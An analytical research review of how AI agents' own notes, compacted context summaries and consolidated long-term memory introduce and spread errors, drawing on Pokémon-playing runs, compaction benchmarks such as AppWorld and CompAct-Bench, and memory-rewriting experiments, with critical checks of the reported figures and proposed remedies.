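By May 2026 Claude had beaten Pokémon Red too, using Opus 4.7. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* points out that Anthropic had by then removed the critic, as well as some hints about the visuals and limits on the memory files. But the harness had also gained tools. Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* mentions one for zooming in on the screen and one for storing screenshots. So this win doesn't show whether the critic did more harm than good.

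For *On getting unstuck*, an essay written after the win, Opus 4.7 was asked about the many times that Claude models had got stuck. It said the common theme was that Claude wrote down a false belief and then acted as though it were true. For example, one version announced that it had found an elevator when it was looking at two tables. A model's opinion about how earlier versions played is weak evidence of the cause, though it matches what happened at Mt. Moon.

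### An item noted 141 turns early

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 completed FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps or navigation aids. Hu, a Pokémon fan, tried to replicate this in July 2026 with a small harness. On each turn, Fable 5 got one screenshot and its notes. Every 20 turns a summary replaced the history, but the notes stayed until the model overwrote them. Hu prompted the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Fable 5 won its first badge at turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40, and Hu stopped the run at turn 2,000.

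At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city and deliver it. It first received this item in the game at turn 219. The name could only have come from the model's training.

The note was correct, but like Gemini's note about the Tea, it came from the model's memory of a Pokémon game and not from the screen. Fable 5 remembered the game it was playing, whereas Gemini was playing the original and remembered the remake, FireRed, in which a note about the Tea would have been right. A provenance field would have marked both notes "from training", so the agent still had to check them against the game. According to Hu, Fable 5 did this with another prediction in the same note, that its rival would choose the creature Charmander, and moved on only after the choice had appeared on the screen.

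### Whether such notes still mislead

They certainly misled a small model that Hu ran on a local computer in an earlier version of the harness. The model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on this note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. As at Mt. Moon, the note gave the agent little reason to look for evidence against it, because finding that evidence would have meant trying to move.

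Hu then added a rule to the prompt telling the model to treat notes as past guesses, not ground truth, and to retest any claim that it is stuck. Fable 5 played FireRed with this rule and showed no comparable fixation. But Hu never ran Fable 5 without the rule, so the stronger model may have avoided the problem even without it.

FireRed is also an easy test of notes, because the model has so much prior knowledge of the game. Hu therefore gave Fable 5 a fan-made game that was almost certainly missing from its training, with the same harness and 2,000-turn limit. Hu reports in *The Brave Wanderer* that the model got only to the middle of the first mission. It described itself as "blocked" 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed, although it updated its notes about as often. The fan-made game has harder maps, so the missing knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

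The main failure in the notes this time was missing information. At turn 456, Fable 5 walked past a building that it recognised as probably a Pokémon Center. At turn 1,570, it noted that a quest required it to find a cook at that center, but it didn't connect this with the building it had passed. Near the end, at turn 1,968, it was still guessing in its notes which way the center might be, but it marked the guess with a question mark instead of recording it as fact. The missing information delayed Fable 5 but didn't commit it to an impossible goal.

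Hu later gave fewer instructions. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* describes an August 2026 run in which Fable 5 had no guidance on how to organise its notes and progressed faster than in FireRed. The game was different and Hu had also removed other advice, so this only hints that capable models need little help with the format of their notes.

Newer harnesses let agents rewrite more than their notes. In *Continual Harness*, which grew out of the Gemini runs, the agent alternates between playing and refining its own prompt. A false belief that got into the prompt would reach the agent as an instruction, and Jia and colleagues' tests suggest that a stronger model might be no better at resisting it.

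The public evidence on the newest models covers little of the game. Hu's FireRed run stopped on the road to Mt. Moon, just before the cave where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got trapped. Anthropic's run reached the end of the game, but the company published neither the harness nor a step count, so outsiders can't tell how long Fable 5 spent in the cave or what notes it took there.

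## Summaries that write errors into an agent's working record

The agents that played Pokémon chose what to write in their notes, but an agent has less control over the summary that replaces its history during compaction. A mistake in that summary becomes part of the agent's working record, and the text that could correct it is removed from the context at the same time.

### How each summary feeds the next one

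*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. Codex sets a token threshold somewhat below the size of the context window. When the history exceeds this threshold, the harness sends all of it to the model with a fixed prompt to summarize it. The summary replaces the history in later calls.

Suppose a user asks Codex to fix an error in a file. The agent reads the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests, and the test output is so long that it triggers a compaction. If the summary keeps the patch but omits the test results, the agent may not learn that its fix failed. If it omits the patch instead, the agent may not know that it already chose a fix.

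Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write the general procedure as a formula. At compaction number t, the compressor C, often the same model that runs the agent, receives four texts: the fixed prompt P, which includes the task; the previous summary M(t−1); the history H(t) since that summary; and the most recent step R(t). It writes a new summary:

M(t) = C(P, M(t−1), H(t), R(t))

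The agent continues from P, M(t) and R(t). The next compaction takes M(t) as input but not H(t), so a false statement in M(t) can shape the next summary when the tool output that would contradict it is no longer among the inputs.

The older text usually still exists. OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, keeps the full conversation on disk, and compaction changes only what the model sees, according to its documentation. But summarising the full history from scratch each time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most agents build on the previous summary instead, and Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

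Compaction is still common even with large context windows, because developers often compact long before the window is full. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

### To-dos that no tool output supports

Min and Chen examined 667 summaries that OpenClaw's compressor wrote during 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps for a user. The agent attempted each task three times. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the compressor, and the researchers triggered compaction at about 4,000 tokens so that it would happen during these fairly short tasks.

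OpenClaw's prompt requires five headings, and the compressor lists short entries under each. Min and Chen call an entry supported if a tool output or the previous summary establishes it. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, to estimate whether each entry was supported.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
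| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

An unsupported entry isn't necessarily false. A to-do, for example, is a plan, and plans don't usually appear in tool output. The figure for user requests is high largely because OpenClaw puts the task at the top of that section and Min and Chen don't count the task prompt as a source.

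The shares are also upper bounds, since Jev is strict, and they may be far too high. In a check on 300 decisions and to-dos, Jev correctly classified only 64% of the entries for which annotators (also language models) had found a source. The published accuracy figures imply that about 54 of the 300 entries had no source, but that Jev would have flagged about 137 as having none.

The compressor writes plans because its instructions tell it to. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them call for decisions or next steps. By default, OpenClaw checks each summary's structure, pending requests and exact identifiers, but a to-do that misstates the task still passes.

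### How a list of film titles went wrong

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen set aside nine because the benchmark's solution confused seconds with minutes. For each of the other 35, annotators worked back from the failed test to the action that caused it. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, 3 contradicted tool outputs, and 4 were supported.

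In one task, the user wanted to reply to a friend, Leslie, with film titles "as per their request". The user's note contained more titles than Leslie had asked for, so the agent had to find the request and select the right ones. During compaction, the compressor wrote the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message". This restatement left out the words that limited the list. The agent followed the to-do and sent every title in the note, even though its prompt still contained the user's original instruction word for word.

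In 15 of the 29 runs, the error was an entry that restated the task and changed its meaning. In five others, the compressor added a deliverable that the task didn't call for. For example, it added the to-do "Verify and report the resulting transaction" to a task to refund a payment, and the agent submitted a transaction number when no answer was required. The three contradicted entries included a wrong payment total for one roommate, which the agent then added into its final sum.

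These counts are less precise than they look because nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single task. If each combination of task type and failure pattern counts only once, 15 of 19 failures followed a summary entry, still a large majority.

An agent can still complete a task with a bad entry in its record. One user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, but the log needed a "no" on that line. All three runs carried this entry, and two of them failed while one succeeded.

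### About four unsupported entries in every summary

Most unsupported entries disappeared quickly. Among decisions and to-dos, 20.5% of the unsupported entries reappeared in the next summary, 10.9% two summaries later and 5.3% three summaries later. Supported entries disappeared almost as fast at first, with 22.6% reappearing in the next summary.

Yet the number of unsupported decisions and to-dos hardly changed, averaging 4.3 in the first summary of a run, 3.9 in the second and 3.8 in later ones. Only about one in five carried over from one summary to the next, so roughly three in each summary after the first were new. Deleting a bad entry once would therefore do little good, and the same may have been true of Gemini's false goals.

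Min and Chen matched entries by their wording, so a false claim that the compressor rephrased would count as one entry that vanished and another that appeared. False claims may therefore last longer than these figures suggest. Even a short-lived entry can do damage. The to-do about the films had to last only until the agent sent the message, and correcting the next summary wouldn't undo that.

### Deleting entries without a source

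Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, checks every new summary before the agent reads it. A program splits the summary into entries and searches the tool outputs for passages related to each. Jev receives the entries, these passages and the previous summary, and estimates the probability that each entry contains information from an output or the previous summary. The program deletes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent receives the filtered summary, which is later an input to the next compaction.

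The researchers tested this on 168 new AppWorld tasks and on 95 tasks from OfficeBench, which involve documents, spreadsheets and email. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Checked summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
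| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The gains range from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The smallest gain is two tasks out of 95, and the average success rate in that setting fell by a point. The gains on AppWorld are more convincing, at 12 and 15 tasks out of 168. The check cost less than a fifth of a cent per task, and the shorter summaries saved tokens elsewhere.

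It is not obvious why this works, because having a source barely predicts whether an entry is right. In the sample of decisions and to-dos, 92.2% of supported entries and 90.6% of unsupported ones were correct. A likely explanation is that deleting entries does little harm here. The user's instruction is always in the prompt, so an agent that loses a to-do can reread the instruction and make its own plan. In the habit log case, the check removed the entry about leaving out meditation, and the agent succeeded in all three runs.

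Deletion sometimes hurts performance. In one task, the check removed a correct note that a message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked this out again from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed two of three runs. The risk would probably be greater in a long conversation, where compaction also replaces the user's earlier messages. The check would have to treat those messages as sources, which Min and Chen didn't test.

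The check also treats the previous summary as a source, so a false entry that gets past Jev once has a source in later checks. The results also depend on the choice of judge. When the compressor model judged its own entries, the results were worse than with no check in three of the four settings.

### Summaries that leave things out

Chen, Pan and colleagues found that summaries fail mainly by leaving things out. They studied two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, on web research (BrowseComp) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), and attribute roughly 90% of compaction failures to omissions. The rest are inventions, distortions and mixtures of these with omissions.

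In one example, an agent is looking for a first name that fits several clues. It has partly verified Tom and has yet to check Declan and Brian. The summary lists only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, so the agent moves on to Declan and never returns to Tom, the correct answer. Nothing in the summary is false, so checking that each entry has a source would not catch the omission.

The errors usually took effect soon. In web research, 97% first changed the agent's behaviour at the next step, and all did within two steps. In software repairs, 60% did so at the next step and 88% within three. These figures measure how soon an error took effect, not how long the effect lasted. The agent that lost Tom went off course almost at once and stayed off course until the end.

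Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 made-up facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters, then asked it 20 questions. It answered 40% correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 60%, so it invented no answers. But a model that invents one answer in ten would still have a 12% chance of inventing none in 20 questions.

The 40% figure is also surprisingly high. The facts averaged about 55 characters each, so 3,000 characters would hold fewer than 3% of them in full. In a later test from the same paper, Sonnet 4.5 answered no questions correctly once the text was compressed fivefold or more. The exact share lost is therefore doubtful, but one would expect heavy loss at this compression.

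An agent can say it doesn't know a missing fact if somebody asks about it, but in ordinary work often nobody asks. Zahn and Chana planted 20 unusual requirements in a simulated project conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. After one compaction 91% of the requirements survived intact, after two 62% and after three 46%. Zahn and Chana report that the model kept working with standard defaults and gave no sign that anything was missing. An omission can thus have the same effect as a false entry, since an agent that has lost the limit of seven may set it to three.

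Summaries can lose a group of facts all at once. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that saw ten facts in a file before the experimenters deleted it. Over many compactions, every summary contained either all ten facts or none. Once, a file search happened to bring the facts back into the context. The next two summaries included all ten, and the third dropped them again.

### The same history, summarised by twelve models

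In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared how well twelve recent models compress an agent's history. They collected 200 tasks in web research, software repair and office work that a fixed agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had each model compress the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then resumed from the summary and could take no more actions than the original run had needed from that point.

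On average the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries from the best compressor, Claude Opus 5, it finished 68.5%. The test is harsh because it limits the agent's actions, and over 90% of failures in each field came from running out of them. The summaries may not account for the whole loss, since even an agent with its full history might sometimes need more steps than the run that set the limit.

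An annotating model listed the pieces of information that the agent needed to continue, about 28 per task. The summaries preserved 69.1% of them, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%, which is about seven omissions and one or two distortions per summary.

In the failed runs, however, distortions were about as prominent as omissions. Among the summaries behind early failures, the annotator found an important omission in 48% and premature commitment, presenting an open question as settled, in 57%. Among runs that used up their actions, the shares were 49% and 46%. A summary could have both problems, and Chen, Chen and colleagues report these rates only for failures, so the figures don't show which problem caused a run to fail.

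In one example of premature commitment, the agent had to identify a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s by merging a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the compaction, it had found Emmanuel College, formed by such a merger in 1991. But "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and the town didn't fit either. In the original run, the agent kept searching and eventually found the right school. Some summaries presented the college as the answer, one of them under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted a wrong answer after two more actions. Summaries from ten of the twelve models led mostly to early failure.

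All twelve summaries also described the town as a gold-rush town, although the question never mentioned gold. The agent had introduced the idea in its own search terms, and the compressors passed it on as if it were part of the task.

Compaction can also correct an oversight. In a search that had already taken 145 rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary included two relevant results that the agent had overlooked, and marked them as unconfirmed. The agent then verified the answer in three actions, whereas the original run had needed 49 more.

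### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. An AppWorld agent that loses a fact can usually query the app again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries on AppWorld with simply discarding the oldest messages. Discarding did as well or slightly better at three of the four context sizes tested. Summaries did clearly better only at the smallest size, by 72.8% to 42.2%.

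Omissions in such a setting tend to waste effort. At the first action after a compaction, agents made about 11 more blocked or failed attempts per 100 than with the recent history intact. These omissions seldom ruin the task, so wrong instructions account for a larger share of failed tasks.

In web research, the agent's history may be the only record of a promising candidate. CompAct-Bench tested how much the summary matters by resuming some runs without one. When resumed three quarters of the way through, the agent finished 7.4% of the web research tasks without a summary and 34.6% with one. For software repairs the figures were 71.9% and 86.1%, because much of the earlier work was already saved in the code.

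The prompts also differ. OpenClaw's compressor has to write to-dos and list pending requests, so it has many chances to misstate the task. A summary of drug facts contains no plan, and Zahn and Chana's 20 questions tested only whether the summary kept the facts.

Min and Chen's counting method could also understate omissions, because their annotators looked for a summary entry that the failing action had carried out, and an omission leaves no such entry. Some errors can be classed either way. The to-do about the films, for example, omitted a limit and so created an instruction that the user never gave. If all 15 restated tasks and the six failures that followed no entry counted as omissions, omissions would explain 21 of the 35 failures, or 60%.

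That would still be well short of 90%. Chen, Pan and colleagues would probably not count the films as an omission anyway. They classify a similar case, in which a request to remove a function from one file became an instruction to remove it everywhere, as an invention. CompAct-Bench suggests the gap also arises because omissions far outnumber distortions when you count pieces of information, but not when you count failed runs.

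The models also differ in size and age, and none of these experiments changed the task, the prompt or the counting method alone. The explanations fit the results, but how much each contributes is unknown.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Checking a summary for omissions requires some indication of what the agent will need later. Slipstream, a system by Chen, Pan and colleagues, provides this by letting the agent keep working from the full history while a compressor summarizes that same history. The agent takes about two more steps in web research, or four in software repair, before the summary is ready.

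A judge, by default the same model as the agent, then checks whether the summary contains the facts and limits the agent used in those steps, and whether it supports the same plan. In the search for a first name, the agent would continue verifying Tom if it had the full history, so the judge would detect that Tom is missing from the summary.

If the judge scores the summary at least 7 out of 10, the agent switches to it and keeps the new steps. Otherwise the system repairs the summary, using the judge's diagnosis and the relevant part of the original text. Slipstream can therefore restore a missing fact, which Min and Chen's check can't do because it only deletes.

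Slipstream solved more tasks than ordinary compaction in all twelve settings, by 1.3 to 8.8 points, and finished 11% to 40% sooner. Without the judge, it kept the time savings but its accuracy was close to ordinary compaction's, so the accuracy gain comes from the judge. Two smaller models also worked well as judges.

The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries in software repair, but a long task goes through several compactions, so these rejections could affect enough tasks to explain a gain of 8.8 points. If the judge rejects 7% of summaries independently, about 30% of tasks with five compactions will have at least one repair.

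The method can test only what the agent uses in the next few steps. If a run will need a supplier's delivery terms forty steps later, the method won't detect that the summary has dropped them. The agent's steps can also be wrong. If the agent has already misread a price, it will keep using the wrong figure, and the judge will confirm that the summary preserves it.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of compactions under repeated summaries, but not in systems that can consult the original text. However, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four frontier models on three benchmarks of long research and programming tasks, and saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not consistently beat an ordinary summary. One possible reason is that agents on such tasks already keep most of their work in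 files. Another is that an agent has to suspect a gap before it looks for the missing text, and an agent that had lost Tom's name would have had no reason to suspect one.

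## Lessons that grow worse as an agent rewrites its memory

An agent usually stops using the summaries it wrote during a task once the task ends. Many agents also save something from each finished task to help with later ones, and an error in this long-term memory can last much longer.

An agent can keep a record of what it saw, what it did and how the task turned out, or it can keep a lesson drawn from one or more records. Suppose the purchasing agent needs 200 pens, gets a quote of 12 dollars for a box of ten and orders 20 boxes. The record contains the quote, the order and the invoice. The lesson might be "divide this supplier's prices by ten to get the unit price". The lesson is shorter and easier to apply, but it gives the wrong price for the supplier's staplers, which are sold singly, and it doesn't mention that it came from an order for pens. An agent that still had the record could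 look that up.

Researchers call it consolidation when an agent rewrites its records into lessons. In many systems this happens after every task. A model receives the current lessons and the newest record, and writes an updated set.

### Agents that copy their past records

Records can spread errors even if the agent draws no lessons from them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that stored only records. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital data, one predicted a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and used their solutions as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

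The more similar a new task was to the one retrieved from memory, the more similar the agent's answer was to the stored answer. This helps when the stored answer is right, but otherwise the agent tends to repeat the mistake. That wrong answer may then enter the memory as an example for later tasks.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 records. The table shows the percentage of tasks it got right under four rules for adding more.

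| Added to memory | Hospital data | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. The last rule did best, but it relies on known answers, which a working agent usually doesn't have.

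Xiong and colleagues also reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the car's true path. Performance improved immediately, and the gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every task or relied on a model to approve what it stored, as one would expect if the agent keeps saving errors it copied from memory.

In a further test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise, with a mean of zero and a variance of 5, to the paths stored in the driving agent's initial records. The agent then worked through 500 test cases without adding to its memory, and they report that its performance dropped rapidly. A predicted path counted as a success if it was less than 2.5 metres from the true path on average. If the noise moved each point independently in both directions, the average shift was about 2.8 metres, so a typical noisy record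 would itself have failed. The drop reflects direct copying, because the memory never changed during this run and errors could not build up. The evidence for a build-up comes from the comparison with true paths.

### Nineteen puzzles and ten rounds of rewriting

Correct records can also produce a bad memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles in the style of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids before and after a change, such as erasing everything except the largest shape. The solver has to write a program that makes the same change to new grids.

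GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. It then received correct solutions to the same 19, one at a time, and rewrote its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it tried the puzzles again with its lessons in the prompt and solved only 10.

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5.4's failure rate on the puzzles as 54%, but the main text gives it as 46%. The appendix lists ten solved puzzles (52.6%) and nine failures (47.4%), so the main text is about right, and the abstract's figure is roughly the share that the model solved.

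When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in one pass, it solved 18. When it updates its lessons one puzzle at a time, its only record of the earlier puzzles is its old lessons, much as a compaction builds on the previous summary.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times. GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% when it updated its lessons one puzzle at a time and 70.0% when it wrote them in one pass. The score after repeated rewriting was again low, but the single-pass score was much lower than the earlier 18 out of 19, so the gap between the two shrank from 42 points to 14.

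The starting score of 100% is also misleading. The researchers later extended the test to 33 puzzles, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. Its average on these was 58.5%. If the 33 include the original 19, its average on those 19 was at most 65%, even if it solved each of the other 14 only half the time. When researchers pick puzzles that a model has just solved, its score is likely to fall on a later attempt even if nothing has changed. Assuming the runs were otherwise alike, repeated rewriting lowered the score on these puzzles by at most about nine points, instead of the 47 that the first run suggested.

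The larger set provides better evidence of harm. The average success rate fell from 58.5% to 55.1% after one round of consolidation and to 38.5% after ten. GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs after one round, and 13 after ten rounds. If the model could solve a puzzle half the time, it would have about a 0.1% chance of failing it ten times in a row, so luck can't explain this. The lessons stopped the model from solving some puzzles but made others easier. The average barely moved after the first round because the model solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time.

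*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a similar split for lessons drawn from single tasks. These lessons often helped on closely related cases but could do harm just outside the conditions where they held. Broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones, and errors accumulated as the agent added more lessons.

### From correct records to bad lessons

One cause is that models combine tasks that don't belong together. The 19 puzzles came from six families with different rules. In one run, the only lesson left after ten rounds of rewriting was to treat the largest shape as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. That makes sense for one kind of puzzle. GPT-5.4 then got a new puzzle in which it had to erase every shape of a certain colour. Its program passed all ten test grids without memory but none with the lesson, because it looked for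 a frame and erased the shapes it should have kept.

Lessons also lose the conditions under which they hold. Zhang and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands for tasks such as heating an egg or examining an object under a lamp. GPT-5-nano, a small model, rewrote a set of lessons 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons contained the advice to always light the target with the desk lamp, which is useful in only about one task in six. The rewrites had also dropped an earlier lesson that an agent can usually cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 with none.

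If an agent sees too many similar tasks, its lessons may instead become too specific. In ALFWorld, one lesson was to put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, although other heating tasks end at a countertop or shelf. In the puzzle tests, an agent that had practised on only one family of puzzles solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

A single rewrite can do a lot of damage. In another ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons into one short procedure for every type of task. The three models that used this memory then completed between 6 and 13 fewer tasks out of 48. The system put the whole memory into the prompt for every task, so one bad update affected all of them. The model began adding new lessons at the next step, which could have restored some of the lost distinctions, but only if new records happened to contain them.

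A lesson's vote count is a poor guide to whether the lesson is still good. In ExpeL, a memory system in which a model votes on lessons, one lesson had 99 votes after 200 updates. It started as concrete advice on using one object, such as a lamp, to examine another. By the end it had become "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which applies to any task. ExpeL counted each edit as a vote and didn't reset the count when an edit replaced the content, so most of the votes were for text that no longer existed.

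### What raw records preserve

If rewriting causes the damage, an agent that keeps its raw records should do better. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a stream of training puzzles with correct solutions, then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families. The table shows the results after 400 updates.

| Contents of memory | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6 |
| Lessons that the model could edit | 43.2 |
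| Lessons that it could only add to | 50.0 |
| Lessons that it could add or delete but not edit | 64.0 |
| Lessons written without seeing earlier lessons | 70.0 |
| Raw records with the solution code | 76.6 |

The table doesn't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that editing lessons in place is the most damaging single step. Forbidding edits raised the score by about seven points, roughly the standard deviation between runs, whereas also hiding earlier lessons from the model raised it by another 20. Old lessons apparently misled the model as it wrote new ones. But hiding them helped only when the model updated its memory after every puzzle. When it updated after every eight puzzles, hiding them lowered the score. Unable to see what it had already written, the model produced so many near-duplicates that the memory outgrew the context window.

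Fewer, larger updates also helped. With 32 puzzles per update, GPT-5.4 ended at 59.0% even though it could edit its lessons. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points, so prompt length was not the problem.

Agents that could choose between keeping records and writing lessons kept many records and wrote few lessons. The records alone accounted for nearly all of the gain, and agents with only the lessons never did better than agents with no memory.

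These records all contained correct solutions. Raw records are much less useful if they contain an agent's own mistakes, as the driving agent's decline showed. Results outside the puzzles were also mixed. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of tasks with past records in its prompt and 75% with lessons from ACE, a method that maintains a playbook for the agent. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE's lessons and 66% with records. Each AppWorld "record" was a summary of one task, so that comparison tests merging tasks more than summarising them.

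Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. Zhang and colleagues had four of them manage their own memory in OpenCode, a coding agent, where they could inspect, revise and delete anything in it.

| Model | No memory (%) | Best score (%) | After 400 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

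Measuring the decline from the best score exaggerates it, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. It is fairer to compare the final scores with the scores without memory. Out of 50 puzzles, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ended up solving five fewer than they had without memory, GLM 5.2 solved the same number, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved four more. GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without memory, so it had little to gain from the lessons. The test included no Claude Fable or GPT-6 models.

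A prompt found by an automatic optimiser recovered part of the loss. It raised the score on the original puzzles after ten rounds of memory rewriting from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt tells the model to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore it if it conflicts with the model's own reasoning. Hu's prompt for the Pokémon agent contained a similar rule about notes.

### A faulty rule that returns after deletion

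An agent that keeps its records can recheck a lesson against them, but the lesson may have already affected those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call the resulting loop "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

Suppose the purchasing agent follows the lesson about dividing by ten when it buys staplers. It budgets 2 dollars for a 20-dollar stapler, and the order goes through because nobody checks the budget. The record shows that the agent divided the price by ten and completed its task. Someone deletes the lesson, but a week later a model searches the records for useful patterns, finds several successful orders that used this calculation, and writes the lesson again.

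Deleting a lesson doesn't change the records it influenced or remove other lessons that a model has already drawn from those records. The error can still stop spreading if the agent never retrieves the affected records, or if a check rejects new lessons drawn from them. Removing everything derived from a bad entry requires a record of which entries led to which others.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in the logs of agents that stored lessons. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. They also identified each lesson's parents, the older lessons in the agent's context when it produced the records the new lesson was drawn from. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference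 was 55 percentage points, for the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

The researchers call these results associations, and task difficulty could also explain them. Lessons about difficult tasks will often look harmful because agents retrieve them for tasks they usually fail. Their parent lessons are likely to be about difficult tasks too, so a lesson and its parent could both be flagged even if neither contains an error.

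The flags are also unreliable for lessons that agents seldom used, because a lesson could be flagged after only three retrievals. If tasks normally succeed 80% of the time, a harmless lesson has a 49% chance of at least one failure in three uses, which is enough to flag it. The appendix gives no group sizes, and the researchers didn't recompute the published rates or check them against the detailed logs.

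Other evidence covers parts of the loop. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.4 had access to its failed attempts as well as its successes. It wrote two lessons describing a rule that none of the puzzles used, apparently because the same fragment of code recurred in its failed programs. So mistakes in records can become lessons, although these mistakes didn't necessarily come from an earlier lesson. Wang and colleagues also gave an agent deliberately wrong lessons for 30 AppWorld tasks. It completed 20% of them, only about one task fewer than the 23% it completed without lessons. With correct lessons, it completed 40%.

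Wang and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would mean planting a faulty lesson, letting the agent work with it, deleting it and seeing whether it came back.

A related claim has not held up in newer models. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) reports that, with an older DeepSeek chat model, a preference for long answers passed from one agent to another through stored records, even without faulty consolidation. The measured effect was zero with DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Liu tested the Claude model only once.

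### Guidance that lasts for one task

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of past tasks but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five records of similar tasks. It can use them as they are, or a model can turn them into guidance in the form of action patterns, an overall strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. After the task, the system stores the new record and its outcome and discards any guidance.

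The system picks among these four options by looking at how they worked on up to ten similar tasks. In the usual case, it gives each option a score:

score = r + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the option's average reward, with more weight on tasks that are recent or closely related. N is the number of similar tasks found, and n is the number of them that used the option. A success earns 1 point, minus 0.05 if the guidance required an extra model call. The square-root term raises the scores of rarely used options so that the agent has a chance to try them. With ten similar tasks, it adds 0.54 to the score of an option that the agent used twice and 0.38 to the score of one that it used four times.

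The experiments tested three open models on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, a simulated web shop and a set of simulated science tasks. After ten rounds of training tasks, agents with discarded guidance completed 59.9% of new tasks on average. Agents that stored only records completed 53.5%, those that stored only lessons 49.0%, and those that stored both 49.3%. Discarded guidance also needed the fewest model calls on average, but it may not have used the fewest tokens, since calls with several full records in the prompt can be long.

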